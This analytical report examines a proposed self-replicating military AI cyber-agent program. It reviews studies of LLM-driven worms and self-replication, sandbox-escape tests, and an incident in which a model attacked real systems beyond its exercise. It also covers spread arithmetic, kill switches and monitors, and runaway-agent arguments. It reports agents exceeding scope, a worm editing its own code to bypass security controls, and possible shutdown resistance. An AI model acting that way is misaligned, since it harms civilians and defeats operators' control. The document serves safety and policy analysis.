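Nobody has published how many comparable agent runs caused no incident. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident runs to 37 pages and the independent analysis to 91, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, the figure of 1,200 counts only agents that used the message board, not those that had the chance to use it but kept to their task.

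The web traffic gives only a rough idea of how often agents attack. In the Canadian case, 13 of 899 requests (1.4%) carried an attack, and in the Education Department case, the known attempt was one of more than 200,000 requests. Hostile acts were therefore a small part of what the agents did. But these shares are not the chance that a run goes wrong, because an agent can send thousands of requests in one run and a single successful request can be enough for a breach.

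The number of incidents is uncertain too. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. Researchers found the RubyGems and Education Department cases partly because the agents had left "oai" in their traffic, and agents from other developers may leave no such signature. These four cases therefore do not show that only OpenAI's agents break into systems without being told to, or that they do so more often than others.

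## Experiments on AI programs that spread and on agents that exceed their limits

Researchers have tested in laboratories whether AI agents can copy themselves to other machines, which OpenAI's agents are not known to have done. AI companies have tested how often agents leave a sandbox. ECHOTRIBBLE would need agents that can spread while staying within their scope, and none of these experiments tested both together.

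### A worm that works out its own attacks

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm driven by a language model and released it into a simulated company network. The network had 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on the researchers' own servers. These included Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, and the researchers gave each machine at least one realistic security weakness. In each of 15 runs, they started one copy of the worm, gave it no information about the other machines and let it run for seven days without help.

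The worm used a single open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Guan and colleagues do not name it, but it dates from 2025 and fits on one data-centre GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models. They did not retrain the model for hacking.

On average, the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the 33-machine network. The copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations, and two runs reached a seventh. The paper reports that the worm controlled 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing by the 31.3 weaknesses instead.

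The researchers counted a copy only if the worm had placed its code on the new machine, installed what it needed and started an independent agent there. Because the worm could alter its own code, they did not rely on its logs alone. Separate programs inspected each machine for signs of a break-in and a running agent, and the results include only what both the logs and the inspections confirmed.

The worm identified the right weakness in 785 of 954 attempts, took control in 346 and copied itself in 306 (32%). It still reached most of the network because different copies kept retrying the difficult machines. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent with a mediocre model could therefore spread widely if nothing limited its attempts. Faulty attack code caused most of the failed break-ins, and on a live network such code might crash a service even if the agent never got in.

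### Why one patch does not stop it

WannaCry used a flaw that Microsoft's patch fixed. The worm built by Guan and colleagues did not depend on a single flaw, because it examined each machine, identified a likely weakness, wrote an attack and tried something else if that failed. It also used public security notices to attack three machines through flaws that became known only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

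The worm can also run without an AI company's servers, so no company can cut off its access to a model. When it captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it can install its model there, and copies on weaker machines send their requests to that machine. If defenders shut down one GPU machine, the copies can use another.

The main runs did not fully test whether the worm could run its model on captured machines, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs and ran the model from a shared pool. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured machine in 69% of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than it would from a single GPU.

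The network was also very easy to attack, because every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other, with no antivirus software or active defence. The worm made no effort to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation" and points out that defenders could stop such a worm by dividing up the network, isolating machines, cancelling stolen credentials and patching. The 62% figure is therefore not a forecast for ECHOTRIBBLE. It would be least misleading for the organisations Anderson worries about, which have nobody to take these steps.

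The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network because each machine required hundreds of queries to the model. That would give a defender, or an operator who had made a mistake, some time to react, though faster hardware would shorten it. ECHOTRIBBLE's operator might not be able to use that time, because the agents would hide and send few reports.

The experiment makes the Army's laptop example more plausible, because one program crossed between Linux, Windows and smaller devices, though no iPad or Mac was included. Guan and colleagues suggest that states could combine the same abilities with "target discrimination", but they did not test whether a worm like this can pick out its target, because they had told it to capture as many machines as possible.

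### Safeguards the worm could not reach

Guan and colleagues used several barriers to keep the worm in their laboratory. They blocked traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule allowed it, and they cut the servers' own routes to the outside. When the worm tried to download software, it received files from a local store that imitated the internet. A cryptographic check prevented anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the test environment. Other programs monitored these barriers and repaired any that failed. The researchers report that the precautions were sufficient.

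The researchers insisted on keeping all the barriers outside the machines that the worm could control, because it had changed its own code several times without being told to. It did this after a break-in or a copy failed, including to get around local security controls.

This is a serious problem for ECHOTRIBBLE because the Army would not control the layer beneath the agent on an adversary's computer, whereas the researchers controlled that layer in their experiment. An expiry date or a cap on copies would have to be built into the program, and the agent might have administrator rights on the machines where it ran. Built-in limits could still work, since the reported changes were occasional and followed failed attempts to attack or copy, and the researchers do not describe the worm as trying to escape the laboratory. But the Army would need to test whether its limits hold when such attempts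 fail, as well as when they succeed.

### Copying a whole model

Guan and colleagues gave their worm special tools for copying itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, tested whether general-purpose agents could carry out every step of spreading with ordinary tools. The researchers told an agent to break into a named server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. Each server had suitable GPUs, one simple security flaw and no defences.

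| Model | Release | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Not given | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

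Claude and GPT installed a Qwen model rather than copying themselves, because they run on their companies' computers and have no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Their results measure how well they can break into a server and set up an AI system there. The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied their own weights.

Air and colleagues report the rates without refusals, which are a better guide to a military agent because the Army would be unlikely to choose a model that refused to attack. The rates are probably already out of date, since success rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

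The researchers also showed that copies can make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States, the copy there attacked one in Finland, and the copy in Finland attacked one in India. Each server had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it while the last copy was still working. This single demonstration does not establish a success rate. In separate tests of later steps in a chain, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second server and 6% on a third, excluding refusals.

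In some runs, mostly with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this. The download did no harm, but it brought an outside company's service into the operation. ECHOTRIBBLE's scope would have to cover such services too.

In earlier tests, agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, so they did not have to break in. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves at least once in ten trials, and the best did so in 70% of trials. Air and colleagues also cite evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute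 saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

That last finding is little reassurance about ECHOTRIBBLE, because the Army would tell its agents to copy themselves. Whether they would make unnecessary copies matters more. A 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Air and colleagues, found that over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. A military agent that was running late or losing copies might do the same.

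### Computing power against stealth

An AI model's size makes it hard to copy across a network unnoticed. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-centre GPUs. Copying it takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. The transfer would stand out on most office networks, and the model would then keep an expensive processor busy. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to this kind of spread outside a laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into.

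A model of that size is poorly suited to CFIC's requirements for stealth and low use of computing resources. An ordinary laptop or an iPad could not run it.

A smaller model would spread more easily because more computers could run it. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single GPU, did better than the larger Qwen model and matched GPT-5.4. According to Air and colleagues, it is also small enough for the best consumer graphics cards. Pan and colleagues found that a model with about 14 billion parameters, which a mid-range PC can run, copied itself in 30% of trials, though it did not have to break in first. Hardware is therefore becoming less of an obstacle. But neither group showed a model that could hack from one everyday device to the next while using few resources and staying hidden.

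The worm built by Guan and colleagues gets around the problem by having one strong machine do the AI computation for many weak ones. In their network, 5 of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs. This arrangement creates steady traffic inside the network, and it works only if the worm can capture a GPU. If the target's network had none, an ECHOTRIBBLE agent might look for one on civilian machines, since cloud providers, research centres and companies own many GPUs. The owners of any machines it captured would lose processing capacity even if the payload never ran.

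If the Army ran the model on its own servers instead, computing power would not limit the copies, but the Army could stop them from planning by switching the model off. The need for a large model seriously limits only copies that must work without a connection.

### Leaving a weakened sandbox

Guan's and Air's agents had orders to break in, so their success is not evidence that they would ignore a limit. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests whether a model will ignore limits by putting it in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recording whether it uses credentials or files from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Claude Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's safety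 tests, has a section on sandbox escapes, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Mythos 5.2 is a useful comparison because it has fewer cybersecurity restrictions than Claude Fable 5.2, the version open to everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model and that organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

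Mythos 5.2's rate was less than a twelfth of Mythos 5's, and a loss of skill does not explain the drop. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A developer can evidently make a model both better at hacking and less likely to leave its sandbox. This is among the most encouraging results for ECHOTRIBBLE because it suggests the Army would not have to choose between an effective agent and an obedient one.

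It is less clear why the rate fell. Anthropic may have taught the model to respect limits in general, or the model may have become better at recognising this kind of test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Because rates differ so much between models, nobody can assign one to ECHOTRIBBLE without knowing which model it would use and how its contractor would train it.

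A test by the UK AI Security Institute came closer to ECHOTRIBBLE's conditions because the model, like a military agent, had orders to attack and no cybersecurity safeguards to stop it. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

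In one transcript that Anthropic analysed, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic adds that its models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been set, which matches the pattern in OpenAI's incidents. The Army would presumably train and rehearse its agents on simulated networks, so it would have to make sure they did not mistake a real water utility for part of an exercise.

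### From a test to a mission

Some tests deliberately give a model easy access to something forbidden, such as a key that would make its task easier, and measure how likely the model is to use it. How often an agent exceeds its limits in deployment also depends on how often such opportunities arise, which these tests do not measure.

The opportunity is rare in most ordinary work. Anthropic reported that a group of unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1, an intermediate version, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. This figure can't be compared directly with the sandbox rate for Mythos 5.2, which is more than 300 times as high. A completion is a single response, whereas a scenario may involve many, and the figures cover different models and probably different kinds of action. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which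 Anthropic rated as low in severity.

For ECHOTRIBBLE, the sandbox rate could just as easily be too low. An agent moving through a foreign network would keep finding passwords and connections to other organisations' machines. If it had a 3.1% chance of misusing each one, independently of the others, it would have an even chance of leaving its scope at least once after 22 opportunities. At 39%, the chance would be 63% after two opportunities. Real opportunities would not be independent, since an agent that respects one boundary may be more likely to respect the next. The Army could get a better figure by rehearsing on copies of target networks with imitation civilian systems attached, and by counting both the opportunities the agents took and those they passed up.

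## Can the spread be calculated and limited by design?

Nobody outside the project can calculate how far ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would spread, because no public data show how often they would make mistakes. Arithmetic can still show how low the error rate would have to be to contain the agents, and which design limits would help. The rates below are illustrative unless they come from a named experiment.

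### The chance that a copy gets out

Let p be the chance that an agent goes outside its scope when it moves to another machine. If the moves are independent, the chance that all n of them stay inside is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a mission takes 500 moves, such as 25 by each of 20 copies. If one move in 10,000 goes wrong, the chance of an escape is about 5%. At one in 1,000 it is 39%, and at one in 100 it is 99%.

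A commander who wanted to keep the chance of an escape to 1% would need an error rate of about one in 50,000 moves. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Eubank's record, the Army would have to see about 150,000 moves without an escape to be 95% confident of that rate. Automated rehearsals could produce that many moves, but the result would hold only for networks similar to those used in the rehearsals.

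### What happens after an escape

A copy that has left the scope may copy itself again. If each stray copy makes R further copies on average, one escape leads on average to R copies in the next generation, R² in the one after, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, counting the first copy, is 1/(1 − R), which is 2 copies for R = 0.5 and 10 for R = 0.9.

Individual escapes vary widely around these averages. In the standard model, where the number of offspring per copy follows a Poisson distribution, about 41% of escapes at R = 0.9 end with the first copy, and the rest average about 16 copies.

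If R is above 1, growth can continue until vulnerable machines run out, owners patch them or a built-in limit takes effect. At R = 1.5, one escape leads on average to 171 copies after ten generations. Even so, about 42% of single escapes would die out by chance.

| Moves that leave the scope | Chance of an escape in 500 moves | Average stray copies, R = 0.5 | Average stray copies, R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
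| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 10 | 50 |

R is the number of machines a copy tries, multiplied by its success rate. Guan and colleagues built a laboratory worm that produced a new copy in 32% of its attempts. At that rate, a stray copy that tried three machines would have an R of 0.96, and one that tried four would have an R of 1.28. One extra attempt could turn an outbreak that dies out into one that can keep growing. Most real networks are harder to attack than that laboratory, but a stray copy might make hundreds of attempts.

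### Identical copies make the same mistake

The escape formula treats each move as an independent chance event. But copies of one agent share the same instructions and usually the same model, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all.

If an average of one move in 1,000 goes astray and the errors are independent, 39% of missions have an escape, usually of one copy. If instead one mission in 1,000 has a fault that sends every move astray, such as a wrong list of addresses, only 0.1% of missions have an escape, but 500 copies escape in each of those. The average is half an escape per mission in both cases. Shared faults therefore make escapes rarer and much larger, and an operator could run many missions without an escape before the first one.

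They also make testing less informative. If the Army rehearsed 150,000 moves on one simulated network, it would miss any fault that appears only on other networks. Fewer rehearsals on many different networks could reveal more.

### Limits that the program carries with it

The Army has had a guide to limiting spread by design for more than a decade. In *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage*, Raymond, Conti and colleagues (2013) surveyed malicious software going back to 1982 and sorted its controls by whether the program decides from what it observes (passive) or someone outside decides and sends an order (active). Two of the four researchers worked at West Point and one at US Cyber Command, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The paper concludes that developers can build cyber weapons that affect only specific systems, but that control is "only as good as the intelligence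 informing its development".

Raymond and colleagues list features that a program could test to check whether a computer is its target, including the serial numbers of attached equipment, the maker of the network adapter, the language settings and the user accounts. A serial number can almost prove a computer's identity, while a language setting only rules some computers out. The first version of Conficker, a worm from 2008, spared computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout or internet address, which protected hardly anyone outside Ukraine.

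Gauss, malware that became known in 2012, had a stricter check. Its developers encrypted the payload, and the program calculated a key from details of the machine it was on, such as the installed software. On the wrong machine, the key would not work. ECHOTRIBBLE's designers could encrypt a destructive tool in the same way, and no misjudgement by the AI model would unlock it. But they would need exact details of the target in advance, and a software update there could prevent the tool from decrypting. The encryption would also restrict only that tool, and an agent with administrator rights can wreck a computer with the operating system's own commands.

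Even a perfect target check does not reveal who depends on the target. The US National Academies note that a cyberattack's indirect effects usually matter more than its direct ones, and that it usually needs more intelligence to succeed than a physical attack does. A foreign ministry's mail server may also carry the health ministry's mail. A partly damaged server can be worse for the systems connected to it than one that has stopped working, because they may detect a lost connection but accept corrupted data.

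Stuxnet limited each infected USB stick to three infections. Adding a hop limit, which restricts the number of generations, would make a cap like this much stronger. If each copy can make at most three more and copying stops after four generations, the total cannot exceed 121, including the original.

The operator could also cap the total number of copies. The first program might start with permission for 20 further copies. Each time a program copied itself, it would use up one permission and split the rest with the new copy, so there could never be more than 20 further copies, even if the programs had no contact with one another. The mission might fail if copies that had nowhere left to spread held the unused permissions. The cap itself could fail if someone restored an infected machine from a backup or cloned a virtual machine, because that would duplicate the program along with its remaining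 permissions.

Designers may also weaken their own caps. The Morris worm of 1988 checked whether a machine was already infected, but its author made it ignore the answer one time in seven so it would be harder to eradicate. Raymond and colleagues report that it replicated much faster than he had expected and degraded much of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. An Army contractor could be tempted to do the same, since a strict cap makes it easier for the enemy to remove every copy.

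The 2004 email worm MyDoom and Stuxnet both had expiry dates. How well an expiry date limits a program depends on how fast it spreads. In three days, one copy can become 8 if the number of copies doubles every day, or 4,096 if it doubles every six hours. If a computer's clock is wrong, the program can run past its expiry date, so a careful designer would also limit its running time.

**Restriction to listed networks.** The agent could be designed to connect only to addresses on an approved list. This would lower p directly, but the list would be unreliable inside local networks because private addresses are reused. Raymond and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the agent also examine nearby routers and gateways, though an air-gapped network may offer few such clues. The safest rule would be for the agent not to spread whenever its location is uncertain, but it would then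 miss some genuine targets.

Governments could help by publishing the addresses of hospitals and other protected systems, or by marking those systems with a file that a program can recognise. But a military could put the same mark on its own servers, and an agent that searched for the mark might reveal its presence.

### Limits that depend on the operator

**Recall by signal.** The operators of Flame, malware discovered in 2012, could wipe it from an infected machine by sending it a removal module. Outsiders could trigger WannaCry's kill switch, but an operator can prevent such misuse by signing the removal command with a secret key. Each copy of the malware carries only the matching public key, which can be used to verify a command but not to forge one.

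A recall can end an outbreak only if it reaches nearly every copy or if another limit stops the rest. For example, if a recall reaches 95% of 1,000 copies and the remaining 50 keep doubling, there will be 1,600 copies after five more generations.

The operator could reverse the arrangement and make each copy stop unless it receives regular permission to continue. The spread would then end if contact were lost. But an enemy could also stop the weapon by blocking its messages.

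**Human approval before damage.** In August, Eubank said of the Army's existing agents, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk", according to DefenseScoop. If ARCYBER applied that rule to ECHOTRIBBLE, a person would have to approve the payload on each target. This would not change p or R, because the agents could still copy themselves while they waited for approval. It would limit what stray copies could do, as long as moving and copying were harmless.

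The person would also need to know what else relies on the machine, and an agent that reports rarely may not send enough detail. If the commander instead approves a type of target before release, the decision on each machine again depends on the target check.

The limits that best fit ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements are those designers set before release. These limits cannot correct a mistake the designers did not foresee. An operator could correct it, but would need a connection to the agents.

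| Limit | Works with rare contact | Works in an isolated network | Effect on stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target check | Yes | Yes, with good advance intelligence | Inspecting machines may attract attention |
| Copy or hop cap | Yes | Yes | Helps, because there are fewer copies |
| Expiry date | Yes | Yes, if the clock is right | Helps, because copies disappear sooner |
| Listed networks | Yes | Often unreliable | Little cost |
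| Recall signal | Only after a delay | No | Copies must check for orders |
| Renewed permission | Only with long intervals | No, unless someone carries it in | Regular messages |
| Human approval | Slows each attack | No | A report and a reply for each target |

Design choices could reduce this conflict. An agent that renewed its permission every three days would send few messages, and one bound for an air-gapped system could carry a single permission that expires after a week. But the Army would have to accept that some missions would end before the agent reached its target.

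### The argument that an agent could escape for good

The calculations so far cover agents whose limits work at least some of the time. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes a worse outcome, in which a military agent escapes and nobody can remove it.

They argue that an armed robot that goes out of control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but a program does not, and it can copy itself to many countries. It could also split its AI model among several machines and keep duplicates of each part. If defenders cleaned one machine, the others could replace what was lost. Defenders would have to find every fragment, in networks they often can't inspect.

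Dubber and Lazar expect states to build such agents because the ability to disrupt electricity, fuel and water gives them leverage over rivals. Some might want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack kills or isolates their leaders. Dubber and Lazar also expect competition to push states into fielding agents before they finish testing them.

They concede that in 2025, AI tools already existed for most stages of an attack, but no agent could reliably decide for itself how to carry out the final stage, such as what to disrupt and when. The worm built by Guan and colleagues has since closed part of that gap by planning its own attacks for a week, although its only task was to spread.

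The other gap is that a model split across the internet would run slowly. Suppose a model has ten parts and each handover takes a twentieth of a second. Each word or word fragment would take half a second, and a plan of 1,000 fragments would take over eight minutes. If the agent needed 300 such plans to enter one machine, producing them would take about 42 hours. That would give defenders much more time, but it wouldn't stop the spread, because R depends on how many copies each copy makes, not on how fast it makes them.

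Dubber and Lazar argue that moving such large models would not necessarily expose the agent, because hundreds of gigabytes have left company networks in past breaches without timely detection. They add that an agent could install its full model only on powerful machines and leave tiny programs elsewhere. Their argument is convincing about copying the model but less so about running it, since a model split across machines has to keep exchanging data for as long as it runs.

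ECHOTRIBBLE has some of the features that worry Dubber and Lazar, including self-copying and operation without regular contact. Its reported requirements do not include a model split between countries or copies that rebuild one another, and its agents are supposed to delete themselves. Dubber and Lazar show how a permanent escape could happen, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

### How capable a runaway agent would have to be

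*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers only agents that could run a campaign for weeks or months without supervision, at the level of about ten experienced hackers with a budget of up to $1 million.

The think tank estimated when such agents might arrive by extending two trends in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The software trend reaches one month of work in late 2028, and the cybersecurity trend reaches it in the second quarter of 2030. Both projections start from 2025 models and count a task as achievable if the AI succeeds half the time. Faster progress since then would make the dates earlier, and requiring near-certain success would make them later.

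IAPS thinks the first such agents are unlikely to cause a lasting loss of control. A runaway agent would have to obtain its own computing power, keep pursuing its goals as its memory and circumstances changed, and resist attempts to shut it down. Most would probably die out. Those that sustained themselves might remain a nuisance that police and security companies keep in check. The think tank still treats lasting loss of control as one of two unlikely but catastrophic risks. The other is that an agent attacking ordinary military systems accidentally disrupts nuclear command systems connected to them, and the other side mistakes this for the start of a nuclear strike.

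An ECHOTRIBBLE agent could do serious harm without meeting this threshold. NotPetya could not adapt or obtain resources, and it did most of its damage quickly. A copy that survives three days can be as bad for a hospital as one that survives for years.

### An agent that errs and an agent that resists

An agent that misreads its scope may enter the wrong network, but it will still obey its expiry date, its copy budget and a recall order. These controls limit the damage it can do, even if the designers set the limits too high. But an agent that resists shutdown might delete its expiry date, hide from its operator or start new copies when it detects a recall. Calculating that R is below 1 would then no longer help, because the agent would be working to raise it.

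The Army would want its agents to evade enemy defenders who try to remove them, and an agent trained to do that might treat its own operator's stop order as another threat to the mission, even if it had no wish to survive. IAPS warns that a kill switch written into the model's instructions would fail for this reason. The laboratory worm showed a milder form of the same problem when it made changes to its own code, some of which got around local security controls.

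An enemy could also make an agent resist recall. An enemy that captured the command channel or planted misleading text on a server might redirect the agent against the Army or a third party. Only the operator, therefore, must have access to the recall mechanism, and the agent must not.

The think tank IAPS proposes adding a second AI system that monitors the first and can destroy it. The monitor would have higher privileges, a separate model and a narrower task, and it would shut the agent down in doubtful cases. Using a separate model would make shared mistakes less likely, though two models trained on similar data could still misread the same network. IAPS describes many such safeguards as immature or untested.

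No public evidence suggests that an ECHOTRIBBLE agent would resist its limits. Ordinary error is more likely to cause a failure, because it takes only a wrong list or an unusual network. Designers still have to plan for resistance, because a limit that the agent can remove may look reliable in tests where the agent has no reason to remove it.

### Could an agent be more careful than a worm?

Unlike NotPetya, an AI agent could read file names, staff directories and the labels on connected equipment, identify the network as a hospital's and leave. It could also detect that two organisations share a server, which a fixed check would miss unless someone had anticipated it. These abilities could help an agent cause much less spillover than the worms of 2017.

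Dubber and Lazar unintentionally support this case. They argue that software can interpret networks more easily than a battlefield, because traffic follows published rules and carries labels. They use this to show that an agent could attack reliably, but it could also help the agent avoid the wrong systems. However, the labels show what kind of message a machine is sending, and often don't show who would suffer if the machine stopped.

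Better recognition could also fail to reduce total harm if the agent breaks into more machines. Suppose a worm enters 1,000 civilian machines and damages them all, while an agent recognises and spares 95% of the civilian machines it enters. If the agent also enters 1,000, it damages 50. But if it is better at breaking in and enters 20,000, it damages 1,000, as many as the worm.

When targets are rare, most of the machines a model identifies can also be the wrong ones. If one machine in 1,000 is the target and the model classifies each machine correctly 99% of the time, it will wrongly identify about ten others. An enemy could cause more errors by making a civilian server look military.

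A safer design would let the model block an attack but not authorise one. The payload would run only if an exact, fixed check matched and the model also found no sign of civilian use. A mistake by the model could then cancel a justified attack but couldn't approve one that the fixed check had rejected. This would keep the main advantage of an agent over a worm, provided the Army knew the target well enough to write the fixed check.

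Ordinary code outside the model could enforce the other limits. The model would propose an action, and a small program would block it if the address was not on the list, the copy budget was used up or the date had passed. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than they can test an AI model, because the program has few rules and always applies them the same way.

The program would help only if the model had no other way to act. If the model could type any command on a captured machine, it could copy files or open connections without going through the program. Designers could prevent this by giving the model a fixed menu of tested actions, none of which could change the enforcing code. The agent would lose some of the flexibility that makes it useful, and a mission that needed an action missing from the menu would fail.

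## What the law and military rules require before such a weapon is released

The Army must put some limits on an agent's spread. The law of armed conflict prohibits some weapons and requires commanders to weigh the harm that other weapons may do to civilians. American statutes and Pentagon policies also require reviews before the Army acquires a weapon and approvals before it uses one. None of these rules sets a maximum number of stray copies.

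### The rules and whom they bind

The most detailed treaty rules on sparing civilians are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Four of them bear on spillover:

- Distinction: forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage.
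- The ban on indiscriminate attacks: forces may not use a weapon that they cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the Protocol requires.
- Proportionality: forces may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: forces must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

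The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it, but customary law binds every state. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality, feasible precautions and a ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons as customary law, though it disputes some of the Protocol's wording. Two manuals interpret the law but are not law themselves. The Pentagon explains its reading in the Law of War Manual, which it published in 2015 and revised in 2023. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), written by independent experts convened by CCDCOE, applies international law to cyber operations.

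Many American cyber operations take place outside armed conflict, where these rules do not formally apply, but Pentagon policy is to act consistently with their principles anyway. Another state could still complain that an operation violated its sovereignty. France holds that sovereignty alone prohibits such operations, but Britain disagrees.

The rules impose duties on people, not on software, so a commander who releases an agent that will rarely report must do most of the verifying beforehand. The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to meet, because someone has to notice that the target is wrong and be able to stop it. The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's manual tells commanders to presume that an object is civilian unless the information they have indicates otherwise. An agent built to follow that rule would not attack a machine if it had little evidence that the machine was military.

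The proportionality rule is hard to apply to rare, large failures, such as a shared fault that releases hundreds of stray copies in one mission out of 1,000. The treaty has no formula for deciding whether such harm counts. Some lawyers would say that a commander does not "expect" harm that improbable, while others would count it because one of the machines the copies reach may belong to a hospital.

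### Uncontrolled spread or uncontrolled damage

Stuxnet spread to more than 155 countries but is known to have damaged machinery only in Iran. Whether such a weapon is indiscriminate depends on whether the legal test is how far it spreads or what it damages.

The wording of these rules suggests that malware should be judged by the damage it does rather than by how far it spreads. The Protocol's ban covers attacks "of a nature to strike" military and civilian objects without distinction, and a copy that stays dormant does not strike anything. The Pentagon's manual classes a destructive virus as inherently indiscriminate if it is programmed to spread and destroy uncontrollably within civilian internet systems. That example requires both spread and destruction, and NotPetya comes close to it. The Tallinn experts took the similar view that spreading widely through civilian systems does not by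 itself make malware unlawful if it damages only specific enemy equipment.

The spread itself should arguably count too, because even a dormant copy burdens the machine's owner. The Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. A designer who let an agent put needless copies on civilian computers might breach that duty even if the weapon itself were lawful.

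The damage test fits the text better, but it would be harder to meet with an AI agent than with Stuxnet. A lawyer could examine Stuxnet's target check and disregard its spread to other machines. If an ECHOTRIBBLE agent's model chose what to do on each machine, a lawyer could not assume that a stray copy would stay dormant. The Army would need to show either that fixed code blocked every disruptive action on machines that weren't targets or that the copies could not leave the target network.

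The American test for banning a weapon outright is also narrow, because a weapon fails only if it is incapable of lawful use. Under the Protocol, members determine whether a weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". An agent that was safe only on an isolated military network would pass the American test, because it has at least one lawful use. The commander would then be responsible for keeping it off the open internet.

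### When disabling a computer counts as an attack

The rules on distinction in targeting, proportionality and most precautions apply in full only to an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. According to Biddle, "neutralizing" in the Army's vendor document includes both temporary disabling and deletion. Lawyers disagree about whether either counts as an attack.

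| Effect on the computer | Pentagon's manual | Tallinn experts | International Committee of the Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes offline briefly, then recovers | Probably not an attack | Majority: no | Probably an attack, if the aim was to disable it |
| Needs its operating system reinstalled | Unclear | Split | Attack |
| Needs new hardware | Probably an attack | Majority: yes | Attack |

The Pentagon's manual treats temporary or reversible effects as signs that an operation is not an attack. Israel's deputy attorney general went further in 2020 and argued that loss of function without physical damage is not enough to make an operation an attack. France counts an operation as an attack if the targeted equipment stops providing its service, even temporarily.

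The broad view avoids an obvious problem with the narrow one, under which a state could shut down a country's banks for a week without the rule of proportionality applying. Opponents of the broad view reply that armed forces have always jammed radios without calling it an attack, and that treating every outage like a bombing would discourage commanders from using the gentler method. The line between the two positions matters a great deal in practice. Maersk had to reinstall its servers after NotPetya, whereas a reset could restore Viasat's modems.

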